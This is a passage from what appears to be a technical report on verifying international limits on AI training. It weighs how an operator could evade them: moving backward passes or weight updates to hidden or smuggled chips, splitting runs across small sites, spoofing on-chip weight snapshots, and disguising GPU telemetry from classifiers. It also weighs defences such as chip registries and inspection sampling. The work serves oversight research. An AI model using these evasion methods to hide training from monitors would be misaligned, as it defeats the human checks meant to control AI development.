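Miahi and Belilovsky measured models of up to 7 billion weights, but larger ones appear to behave similarly. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports transfers up to about 100 times smaller, and its tests included 500 training steps on a 30-billion-weight model. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, also used the method to train its Composer 2 model, with generators in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the trainer put the differences in ordinary cloud storage after every step, and each group of generators used them to rebuild the weights.

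Fireworks AI, the cloud company that ran Composer 2's generators, reports a somewhat lower saving. In its *frontier rl is cheaper than you think*, a full copy of the weights is 1,024 GiB and the average difference is 20.3 GiB, or 2 percent. The trainer also sent a full copy from time to time, so total traffic over 50 steps fell by about 94 percent. With differences of 2 percent, an update to the reference model would take 46 minutes to send at 1 MB a second.

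A limit of 1 MB a second would therefore slow the run much less than the 39-hour figure suggests. At 100 KB a second, which is close to the minimum for serving users according to the Alignment Forum post, a 1.4 GB update would take nearly four hours. Erasing memory would disrupt the run more, because a generator can use the differences only if it still has the previous version. It would need all 140 GB again after every erasure, so if erasures came every few minutes, no complete copy could arrive over such a link.

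### Running a model that nobody declared

Compression does not solve the operator's other problem, which is that the generators have to run the model being trained. That model differs from any the operator has declared, and it changes with every update. A company may have good reasons to replace its deployed model every few weeks, but is unlikely to have any for replacing it every 20 minutes.

Prime Intellect faced a similar problem because it could not trust the volunteers to use the right weights. Each generator had to submit a compact record of the model's internal results every 32 tokens. A trusted machine then ran the same text through the correct weights and compared the results. This check was up to 100 times as fast as generating the text, because the machine could process all the tokens at once. Producing the records slowed the generators by about 1 percent. Jaghouar and colleagues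 say the method reliably detects a changed model, even if the only change is that its weights were rounded to fewer bits.

A verifier enforcing a training ban would have a harder task than Prime Intellect, which had the correct weights and saw every rollout that entered training. Prime Intellect's volunteers also wanted their work to be accepted, whereas an operator breaking the ban would have no reason to submit its rollouts for checking. The verifier would need access to the declared model, which a company or state may want to keep secret, and would have to confirm that the chips had done no other work. The Alignment Forum author considers the existing prototypes for this too imprecise to stop a determined developer.

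## Processors outside governance: how many exist and how many are needed

An operator that moves the backward pass off its governed chips needs other processors for two thirds of the run's arithmetic. Take a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the threshold at which Executive Order 14110 required a report, and suppose the operator wants to finish it in 100 days. The backward passes take $6.7\times10^{25}$ FLOP, so the ungoverned pool has to sustain

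$$\frac{6.7\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}}{8.64\times10^{6}\ \text{s}}\approx 7.7\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP per second}.$$

At the reference run's 400 trillion FLOP a second (400 TFLOPS) per GPU, this takes about 19,300 GPUs, while another 9,600 governed ones run the forward passes. Slower processors raise the number:

| Processor | Sustained TFLOPS | Basis for the rate | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
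| H100 | 400 | Reference run | 19,300 |
| Hopper GPU in a GH200 module | 264 | Yuan and colleagues' measurement | 29,200 |
| A100 | 122 | Yuan and colleagues' measurement | 63,200 |
| RTX 5090 gaming GPU | 84 | 40% of peak | 92,000 |
| 64-core server CPU with matrix units | 52 | 40% of peak | 147,000 |
| Server CPU without matrix units | 10 | Rough estimate | 770,000 |
| Grace CPU | 3 | Lian and colleagues' figure | 2.6 million |

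Yuan and colleagues timed single GPUs that fetched their weights from host memory. A cluster would lose some speed to communication instead.

The rates for CPUs vary most. Recent Intel server processors contain matrix units, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once, which let each core do 1,024 16-bit operations per clock cycle. Sixty-four cores at 2 GHz therefore peak at 131 TFLOPS. Assuming that a CPU sustains 40 percent of its peak, as the reference run's GPUs do, is optimistic because CPU memory is much slower.

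The weight update needs no outside processors, because the cluster's own hosts can do it with about the same small slowdown as in the reference run. With Adam and 4 million tokens per step, the update averages only about 6 trillion FLOP per second over the run. Counting processors outside governance therefore helps a verifier against an operator that moves the backward pass, but not against one that moves only the update.

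### Server CPUs and gaming GPUs

Server CPUs are plentiful. The server CPU market grew by 22 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Jon Peddie Research. TechRadar's *CPU shipments fall as consumers pay the cost for price rises* gives a similar figure of 20 percent from Mercury Research. These growth rates don't give the number of units, but AI chip sales can be used to estimate a minimum. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. At two CPUs for every eight GPUs, those chips alone would need about 1.5 million host CPUs.

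Bringing enough CPUs together is difficult. The 9,600 governed GPUs sit in about 1,200 servers with 2,400 CPUs, less than 2 percent of the number needed even if the CPUs have matrix units. At 350 watts each, 770,000 older CPUs would draw 270 MW, twenty times as much as 19,300 H100s. The operator would also have to network the CPUs well enough to share activations and gradients.

Gaming GPUs are a more practical choice. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of desktop graphics cards a year, though few are as fast as an RTX 5090. Renting 92,000 RTX 5090s for 100 days would cost about $77 million at $0.35 an hour per card, the price in Song and colleagues' tests. Each card has only 32 GB of memory, enough for the complete training state of 2 billion weights, and no fast link to other cards, so the operator would have to divide a large model over many cards and connect them through PCIe and an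 ordinary network. The cards alone would draw about 53 MW, too much for one building without a substantial grid connection.

### Accelerators already sold

Data-center accelerators have the memory and links that gaming GPUs lack. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates how many of these accelerators each company has sold, mainly from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. It expresses computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak 8-bit speed with an H100's. In most of its 90 percent intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower, and it does not subtract retired chips.

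Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, and about 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024, summing Epoch AI's quarterly figures from January 2026. All of these chips are too old for the attestation in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service. About 7 percent of those A100s would be enough to run the backward passes.

Epoch AI estimates that, across the companies it covers, buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It estimates that about 16 million were in operation, assuming chips take three months to install. A pool of 19,300 H100s is about 0.1 percent of the amount sold. To rule out such a pool by accounting alone, a verifier would need to locate more than 99.9 percent of the world's AI compute. The required share will rise, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship another 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

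Most of the stock should be easy to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs and production records to trace the chips by country, and finds that 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. But the other 29 percent of the stock is still nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, about 300 times the pool.

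Power is a weak constraint at this scale. The chips would draw 13.5 MW, or 34 MW using Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 to cover the rest of a data center. An operator could hide that load among other machines in a large declared data center more easily than at a new site.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate comes from two calculations that should roughly agree.

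The first estimate starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press reports describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or were allegedly diverted. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90 percent of these. Epoch AI reduces the figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. The detection rate is the most uncertain input, with a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

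The second estimates how many vendors sell such chips in China and how many each sells a year, then adds chips that buyers import without a vendor. Its median is 700,000.

In earlier work using similar evidence, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed quantities implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. According to Epoch AI's comparison, CNAS's full model gave an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled during 2024, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000.

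Official records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used government, trade and corporate records to trace three routes to Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

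The backward passes would need about 3 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate. The uncertainty in that estimate is the more serious problem for a verifier. The interval spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly seventy times the whole pool, so an operator could assemble the pool without making any public estimate look wrong.

Smuggled chips are as capable as legal ones, but they are scattered. Many Chinese sellers have only dozens at a time, and large orders attract attention. One broker's order for 2,400 GPUs triggered an on-site inspection by Nvidia, although Epoch AI lists those chips among its smuggling cases. If China joined a treaty, its government could bring some of this hardware under governance by requiring owners to register it, since reselling the chips is legal inside China.

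### Chips from Huawei

Whether Huawei's chips count as ungoverned also depends on whether China takes part. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI added up the memory available for each chip model, because high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production. The Hudson Institute quotes a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s. This is 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents if each B300 counts as 3.4 H100s, based on peak speed multiplied by bit length.

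Even the low figure is eleven times the pool. But half of the 1.5 million chips are Ascend 950PRs, which Huawei designed for the first stage of inference and fitted with slower memory. Huawei's chips also probably reach a smaller share of their peak speed than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is less mature. If each chip ran at half the speed of an H100, the backward passes would take about 39,000 chips.

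### Training on many small clusters

Many rules would require owners to register only large clusters, so an operator could divide its hidden GPUs among sites below the limit. The strictest published limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would prohibit groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and require monitoring of those above $10^{22}$. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI.

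Rahman (2026), who also works at MIRI, tested this limit with a simulator in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Rahman assumed that each site had at most 16 H100-equivalents and an internet connection of 100 megabits a second, thousands of times slower than the links in a data center.

Ordinary training averages the gradients in every step, which such connections are too slow for. The simulated runs use DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps before the sites average their changes. Compression shrinks those changes by a factor of 150. The sites do more arithmetic than a single cluster would need for the same progress, and the simulator multiplies their total by an efficiency

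$$\eta=\eta_H\,\eta_{\text{comp}}\,\eta_{\text{rep}}\,\eta_{\text{act}}.$$

The first factor covers the loss from averaging less often, and the second covers compression. The third, $\eta_{\text{rep}}$, covers the drift between copies trained on different text, which makes their average worse than a single well-trained copy. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and accounts for most of the loss in most of the runs. The last factor applies when several sites share one copy and have to send each other compressed activations.

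The simulator then makes a separate deduction for model size. A small site can hold only a small model, and training a small model on a very large amount of text wastes computation. The last column below gives the size of a well-planned run on one cluster that would produce an equally good model.

| Target (FLOP) | Sites | GPUs | Hardware cost | Equally good run on one cluster (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
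| $10^{24}$ | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | $1.3\times10^{24}$ |
| $10^{25}$ | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | $6.4\times10^{24}$ |
| $3.8\times10^{25}$, as for Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million | $1.2\times10^{25}$ |
| $10^{26}$ | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | $2.1\times10^{25}$ |

These runs last up to 740 days. Rahman derives this limit by reasoning that a longer run would be overtaken by one started later with better hardware, better software and more money. The limit would be about four and a half months at today's rates of progress, but two years if a treaty slows progress. Rahman finds that the operator could still exceed the thresholds in a six-month run.

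Scattering the GPUs greatly increases the amount of hardware needed at the largest scale. A single cluster of about 3,900 GPUs running at 400 TFLOPS each could do $10^{26}$ FLOP in 740 days, but the 4,706 sites need nearly twenty times as much hardware. The paper's figures imply that the GPUs in this configuration average less than 3 percent of their peak speed, compared with about 40 percent in the smaller configurations, probably because pairs of sites have to exchange activations over slow connections.

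The results are better supported for small runs than for large ones. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used $4.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP, and most of the simulator's coefficients come from experiments with at most 16 copies of the model. Rahman considers it well established that scattered sites can break the thresholds, but warns of substantial uncertainty above $10^{26}$ FLOP. The simulator's assumptions also favor the operator, who is assumed to have enough new text, no sites that finish late and the ability to continue the run for years undiscovered.

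Rahman adds that an operator could supplement tracked chips with older, unregistered ones, since DiLoCo can combine different types. Unlike moving the backward pass off the tracked chips, this would leave them showing all the usual signs of training, because every DiLoCo site runs complete training steps. The operator could hide how large a run is, which would help it evade a cap on training compute but not a ban on training.

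### Finding the hardware

Rahman recommends four measures against scattered training and a good deal of ordinary intelligence work to support them. One is to limit memory as well as speed. Fifty A100s together are no faster than 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 GB of memory, so they can hold a much larger model. Rahman would require registration above 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s. For the same quality of model, the operator would need about five times as many sites, and the cost of a $10^{25}$ FLOP run would rise by roughly half. (MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of this research, says the cost would nearly double.)

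The limit may not cover gaming GPUs. Rahman says it would not affect rendering farms because their cards do not use high-bandwidth memory. If only that type of memory counts, an operator could put 75 RTX 5090s at one site, with 2,400 GB of memory in total, and stay within both limits.

A chip registry would be the most effective measure against an ungoverned pool of any kind. Owners would have to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. Newer chips could also help verify their location by responding to signals from servers at known locations. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick response shows that the chip is nearby. Most existing chips lack this function and cannot have it added later, which leaves a gap for as long as they remain useful. Scher and colleagues would therefore locate existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, inspections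 and intelligence agencies.

Large purchases also leave evidence. At Rahman's prices, 19,300 H100s with their servers and network would cost about $970 million. An operator could split the purchase among front companies, but Rahman compares this to breaking up bank transfers to avoid reporting rules, which financial investigators already know how to detect. Rewards for whistleblowers would work best against operations with many sites, because these need far more people for installation and maintenance than a single hidden cluster does. Short-notice inspections could follow up on suspicions, and evidence from one site might expose the others.

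Rahman rejects both limiting internet speeds and monitoring traffic. Speed limits would raise costs sharply, but governments would have to impose them on households too. Monitoring would reveal little, because the sites need less than 40 megabits a second and can disguise their traffic patterns.

Rahman rates both the registry and whistleblower rewards as highly effective against companies and other private groups. None of the measures gets that rating against a state, which can protect its suppliers and punish informants.

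### Whether better chip accounting would be enough

Shavit argued that untracked hardware sets a lower limit on the size of run that verification can reliably detect. This limit is easy to estimate. If a verifier fails to find $n$ GPUs that each sustain 400 TFLOPS, then in $T$ seconds they can do

$$4\times10^{14}\,nT\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Forty such GPUs could exceed Scher and colleagues' $10^{24}$ FLOP limit in 740 days. If the verifier missed 0.1 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the missed chips could do about $7\times10^{25}$ FLOP in 100 days. On this view, even perfect monitoring of the governed chips cannot rule out training below the limit.

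One could accept that calculation and still object that offloading is a distraction, because the verifier's main failure was losing track of the 19,300 GPUs that handle the backward passes. Those GPUs could complete the whole $10^{26}$ FLOP run by themselves in 150 days instead of 100, so the governed chips save the operator 50 days. More sensors on the governed chips would do little to help the verifier keep track of the GPUs.

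For pretraining, the objection is largely right. Using governed chips can speed up a hidden pool by at most 1.5 times, so preventing their use would reduce the pool's training throughput by at most a third. Halving the number of missing GPUs would reduce it by half. A verifier concerned only with pretraining should therefore spend any additional money on finding chips, unless it has already found nearly all of them.

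The objection fails where a small pool of ungoverned processors is enough. In reinforcement learning, governed chips can generate the text while about 54 hidden GPUs update a model as large as the reference run's. Those GPUs would hardly matter on their own, since they would need more than nine years to pretrain the same model. They make up fewer than three in every million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and a registry is unlikely to be accurate enough to reveal that they are missing. A registry also wouldn't help against an operator that moves only the weight update to host CPUs, because those CPUs are part of the declared cluster.

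## Weight snapshots taken on the chip

A chip registry would miss 54 hidden GPUs and would not list an optimizer running on the host. But in both cases, the governed chips must hold the weights of the model being trained, because they cannot run even a forward pass without them. Shavit's 2023 proposal uses those weights as evidence. Shavit does not discuss offloading, so the conclusions below about split training steps are inferences from his design.

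### From snapshot to inspection

At random moments, the chip's firmware interrupts its work and copies the weights in the chip's high-bandwidth memory to the host, which stores them. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy holds only that chip's share of the weights, called a shard. The firmware also computes a hash of the shard, a short code that changes if even one weight does. It either keeps the hash in on-chip storage that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew when a snapshot was coming could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

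The operator must also keep a training transcript of every run, containing the code and settings, the data in the order it was used, and regular checkpoints of the whole model, including the optimizer state if the run uses Adam. Inspectors later pick chips at random, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the operator must produce the matching shard and the transcript of the run that created it. Shavit wants physical inspections because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation, and most such attacks leave visible damage.

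The verifier then has to establish that the transcript leads to the shard. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier repeats only selected segments, starting from one checkpoint and training on the recorded data up to the next. The hardware never produces identical results twice, so the verifier accepts a result within a small distance of the recorded weights. Shavit took this method from "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues devised in 2021 to help settle who had trained a model. Both sides would oversee the computers that do the checking, which would have no outside connection, so the verifier would never see the operator's data or weights.

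### How many chips to inspect

Suppose the operator owns $C$ chips that can each do $a$ FLOP a day, and uses some of them for a run of $H$ FLOP lasting $T$ days. The run needs at least $H/(aT)$ chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability $H/(aTC)$. Each chip saves $f$ snapshots a day on average. The chance that a participating chip saved at least one during a monitoring period of $T_m$ days is therefore $1-e^{-fT_m}$. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance $q$ that inspecting one chip turns up a snapshot from the run:

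$$q = \frac{H\,(1-e^{-fT_m})}{aTC}.$$

The run spans $T/T_m$ periods. If inspectors examine $s$ chips in each, they miss every snapshot with probability $(1-q)^{sT/T_m}$. To find at least one with probability $p$, they need

$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T}\cdot\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

One row of Shavit's table covers a hypothetical model with 280 billion weights and a training run of $9.9\times10^{24}$ FLOP. 314 H100s running at peak speed could finish that run in a year. With 0.1 snapshots a day and a 30-day window, inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detection if the operator owned 100,000 chips, or about 77,000 if it owned 10 million.

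These figures apply to a compute cap only if the run reaches twice the threshold $H$. A snapshot from the first $H$ FLOP does not show a violation, since the operator could have stopped there. Under a ban on training, a snapshot from any point in the run is evidence of a violation.

The reference run would be easier to catch because its GPUs run at 40 percent of peak, so the operator needs more of them. If its 1,024 GPUs belonged to an operator with 100,000, inspecting about 40 chips a month would give a 90 percent chance of detection over the 178 days. The run would leave about 18,000 snapshots. If eight GPUs share one copy of the model, each shard is 17.5 GB and takes about 0.27 seconds to cross a fifth-generation PCIe link. Even if the whole cluster paused for every transfer, it would lose about half a minute a day, plus the time for hashing.

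### When the host runs the optimizer

Moving the weight update to the CPU barely affects this scheme. The 16-bit weights stay on the GPU for the forward and backward passes and change every four seconds, so the snapshots still capture them. Verifiers need the optimizer state to repeat a segment of training, but they get it from the transcript rather than GPU memory, so it doesn't matter which processor computed the update. The transcript only needs to record details of the offloading that change the mathematics, such as ZeRO-Offload's one-step delay. Without them, the repeated segment will end at different weights.

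An operator that breaks a ban on training cannot submit an honest transcript, so it would have to present the run as inference. Shavit suggests in a footnote that verifiers could take snapshots of inference and check them in a similar way. This check could be much stricter than the one for training, because a declared model's weights are fixed and the shard should match them exactly. The strictness matters for reinforcement learning, where Miahi and Belilovsky found that a step leaves about 99 percent of the 16-bit weights unchanged. The remaining 1 percent would still be about 87 million weights on each GPU of the reference run, and changing any one of them changes the hash.

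### When the weights stream through the chip

If the operator keeps the weights in host memory and sends them to the GPU layer by layer, a snapshot catches only the layers on the GPU at that moment. In the reference run, these might be the layer in use and the next one, at 1.75 GB each. One layer is enough to identify a model, since two runs would essentially never produce the same 875 million numbers. Shavit argues that a false transcript for a shard is probably as hard to construct as one for a whole model, as long as the shard includes more than one weight matrix. A complete layer of a language model contains several.

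Making sure that the firmware copies the right part of memory is much harder. Streaming leaves most of the GPU's memory free. MegaTrain needed only 3.83 GB for its layers, regardless of the model's depth. An operator could fill 17.5 GB with a shard of a permitted model, declare that region as the weights, and pass the real weights through a region declared as activations. Firmware that relied on the declaration would record the permitted model every time, even if it took snapshots at random times. Copying all 80 GB would take about 1.25 seconds and would capture the real weights too, but the verifier would still have to recognize them among the other data.

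### When the backward pass runs elsewhere

When the backward pass runs on hidden hardware, the governed chips still need new weights after every update, so their snapshots match no declared model. The verifier has to inspect more chips if fewer of them take part. If 341 governed GPUs out of a stock of 100,000 do the forward passes, a 90 percent chance of detection over 178 days requires about 120 inspections a month. A short run also leaves fewer snapshots to find. If 1,024 governed GPUs generated text for a two-week reinforcement learning run like INTELLECT-2, a quarter of them would save no snapshot, and inspectors would need to examine about 300 chips in the month the run ended.

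Snapshots also help enforce a compute cap, because a true transcript covers all the training that led to the recorded weights. A verifier could use it to calculate the full $6N$ FLOP per token, including the part that ungoverned processors did.

The scheme can't detect training that doesn't change the weights on the governed chips. If an operator trained only a side network on hidden hardware, as in MobiLLM, every snapshot would exactly match a permitted model.

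### Can an operator fake the transcript?

Shavit left open how to detect false transcripts reliably. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested several methods, mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They found that a model briefly fits text it has just trained on better than other text. A verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that the transcript assigns to it. Their new tests, using 1 percent of the data, add about 1.3 percent to the computation required for the original run.

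They also derive the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset. Changing one item changes both, so an operator cannot pick data that would steer a false run toward the weights it wants to explain.

An operator with a hidden pool of processors might train there and then present the result as the next checkpoint of a declared run. Choi and colleagues simulated something close to this by joining the checkpoints of two separate runs. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the training text from before it. Undeclared data added to a declared segment was harder to detect, because the memorization test missed it, though repeating the segment's training revealed it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defenses would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, as well as small changes to the weights.

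The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data and nobody can fix the order in advance. This is a serious gap for a rule that permits a limited amount of reinforcement learning. Under a complete ban, the verifier needs only proof that the weights in the snapshot are not those of a declared model, and does not need a transcript.

Cryptography could in principle replace these statistical tests. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that cover the forward pass, backward pass and update of every step, using data and weights the trainer has committed to. Such a proof would be valid whichever processor did the work. The obstacle is the time required. *Training Witnesses* cites a system that takes just under a second per update for a model of 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to model size, an update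 of the reference model could take nearly two hours instead of four seconds. A valid proof of one run also does not rule out another run that nobody declared.

### Evidence that offloading does weaken

Other proposed checks depend more on what the accelerator holds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists possible safeguards against false transcripts, including requiring that the verifier can reproduce the optimizer state and checking that the code has the structure of gradient descent. If the CPU runs the optimizer, an on-chip log contains neither the state nor the update code. The verifier then has only the operator's copy of the state, which no hardware has authenticated. If the backward pass also runs off the chip, the on-chip code contains no gradient descent.

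*Training Witnesses* offers a partial remedy. Its software records a fingerprint of the weights and optimizer state before and after every update, so swapping either between steps breaks the chain of records. This slowed training by at most 19 percent on models of up to 2 billion weights. But the practical version relies on the trainer being unable to alter or imitate a disguised program that runs beside the training software. That may be a reasonable assumption for the research leaderboard the system serves, but it is a weak one for checking a government that controls the host.

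How much the host can interfere with Shavit's own scheme depends on where the logging happens. If the firmware keeps the hashes on the chip, the host can still lose or alter a stored shard, but the operator is then left with a hash it cannot explain. If the hashes go to an outside server, the chip waits for an acknowledgment, so a host that blocks the message stops the chip. For chips that cannot attest to their own firmware, Shavit proposes permanently attaching a host CPU that can attest to its own, and letting that CPU manage the logging. How far the log can be trusted then depends on how well the CPU is protected.

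Baker and colleagues raise a related danger, that a malicious CPU could send unlogged instructions to a compliant AI chip. They suggest that chips check one another's certificates before working together. They also doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips would withstand determined attackers. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-center GPUs NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

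### Finding the weights and exempting other work

Shavit proposed two ways to locate the weights in memory. The firmware could log the chip's compiled code and the regions that supposedly hold the weights, and the verifier could later check that claim against the code. Alternatively, a trusted server could approve all code before the chip runs it, much as Apple does for iPhone apps. Baker and colleagues develop this into a declaration before each job, in which the operator states whether the job is training or inference and which memory locations or data packets will carry the weights. Including packets would cover streamed weights. They still list checking such declarations against deliberate disguise as an unsolved problem.

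Another approach tests the memory as a whole. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that secure hardware could compare a chip's memory contents with its declared workload, though it describes verifying the absence of large training runs as difficult overall. Baker and colleagues describe a device that sends a cluster enough data to fill its memory and checks that the cluster can return the data. If the test covers only the accelerators, the operator could evade it by offloading the weights to host memory during the test and restoring each GPU's 17.5 GB in about a quarter of a second afterward.

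The chips the scheme leaves out are a larger gap. Scientists use the same accelerators for work such as climate modeling, and Shavit saw no simple way to tell such jobs from training. He accepted that some chips would have to run without the logging firmware until better methods exist. He also wanted to spare education and small-scale research the burden of compliance. His guarantee covers only the chips the operator allows the verifier to monitor. Baker and colleagues would reduce the need for exemptions by having the verifier rerun parts of declared scientific jobs, for example from one saved state of a physics simulation to the next.

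Even a small exemption would give an operator the ungoverned GPUs it needs. If an operator with 100,000 GPUs could exempt 1 percent of them, it would have 1,000 unmonitored GPUs inside its own data center, more than the 683 that the reference run's backward passes require. Exempting about one chip in 1,850 would provide the 54 GPUs that could handle the updates in reinforcement learning.

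## Recognizing training from GPU telemetry

Unlike weight snapshots, a monitor based on telemetry doesn't require new firmware or records that an operator may not want to share. NVIDIA's GPUs already report their power draw, temperature and memory use through NVML, a management library, and these readings contain nothing from a model's weights or data. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the readings are enough to tell training from other work, even when someone disguises the training.

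### Nine counters, read once a second

The monitor reads nine counters: how busy the GPU's cores and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Reading them does not slow the GPU. An earlier monitoring proposal relied on a profiling tool that adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to a program's running time.

Rahman and Tajdari collected 445,310 sets of readings from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop card to the B200. They count 162 distinct workloads, although their category breakdowns add up to only about 150. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs, and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific simulation, rendering or cryptocurrency mining. The software disguised its activity in 421 of the training runs.

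To classify a run, the monitor divides its readings into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and computes 166 features for each, such as the average power or how regularly the GPU's activity repeats. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies each window as training or not. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and the trees vote on the result. The forest classified 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others.

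When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the training data, the classifier was still more than 99 percent accurate on that model. But classifiers trained on data from a single consumer GPU often scored below 50 percent on data-center GPUs, so a verifier would need examples from a range of hardware.

### Five rounds between monitor and evader

In each of five rounds, the two researchers designed disguises that exploited weaknesses in the current classifier, then retrained the classifier on the results. They ended with 20 families of disguises. The classifier always detected disguises it had trained on, but a real operator would try to use one that the verifier had never seen.

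Leave-one-strategy-out testing simulates this situation. The classifier trains on undisguised runs and all but one family of disguises, and the test measures how often it detects the omitted family. The last column below shows the results of repeating this for each family.

| Round | Class of disguise | Detected by the classifier from before the round | Detected after retraining, with the family left out |
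|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the signs over several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The average over all 20 families was 92.2 percent, with five families below 90. In round 5 the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, which let it hide up to 94 percent of its training from the round 4 version. After retraining, the classifier detected 87 percent of unseen disguises of this kind when the training changed the whole model, but only 43 percent when it used LoRA. Fine-tuning is therefore the weak spot here, as it was when the backward pass moved to other processors.

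Disguises that used several GPUs were the easiest to detect. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the distinctive traffic between GPUs, which they say the classifier learned to recognize over NVLink. None of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier can only have detected the traffic's side effects, such as regular pauses in the GPUs' work.

Leave-one-strategy-out testing measures how well the classifier recognizes training under a new disguise that has something in common with those it was trained on. In all 20 families, the GPU still does the training, and the disguise changes how that training looks in the telemetry. Offloading moves part of the training off the GPU, so the average of 92.2 percent is a poor guide to how well the classifier would recognize offloaded training.

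### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari expect physical limits to preserve defenders' advantage. Training on a token takes about three times the arithmetic of running the model on it, and therefore about three times the energy. An operator can spread that energy use over a longer time or train on less text, but cannot train on the same text with only the energy that inference would use.

The argument is correct for a fixed number of tokens, but the counters don't measure that number. One training step of the reference run, on 4 million tokens, takes as much arithmetic as a forward pass over 12 million tokens, so a verifier who sees only the energy cannot tell whether the GPUs ran that step or processed 12 million tokens of users' prompts. To apply the argument directly, the verifier would also need a trustworthy record of how many tokens the GPUs processed.

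Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. They conclude that a classifier has to look at how the readings change over time, and their two-stage classifier ignores absolute power levels when it separates training from inference.

### What the counters show when the update moves

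None of the 20 families moved the weight update or the backward pass to a CPU or another machine, so the effect of offloading on the counters is untested and has to be inferred from the work that remains on the GPU.

Moving the optimizer update to the hosts should change a large run's GPU telemetry very little. The reference run's update takes the GPUs less than a millisecond, far too short to show up in once-a-second readings. With the update on the hosts, each GPU waits at most about 145 milliseconds per step, and its memory use hardly changes. The transfers add to the PCIe readings. The forward and backward passes stay on the GPU, along with nearly all the energy use, so a classifier that recognizes the run without offloading would probably recognize it with offloading too.

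The effect is larger for a small lab with one GPU and small batches, where the GPU can sit idle for about half of every step while the CPU works. The closest test used a family of disguises that padded training with idle time, in one case up to 95 percent of the total. The classifier detected 97.6 percent of these without training on that family. This is encouraging, but the GPU still did its own updates in those runs.

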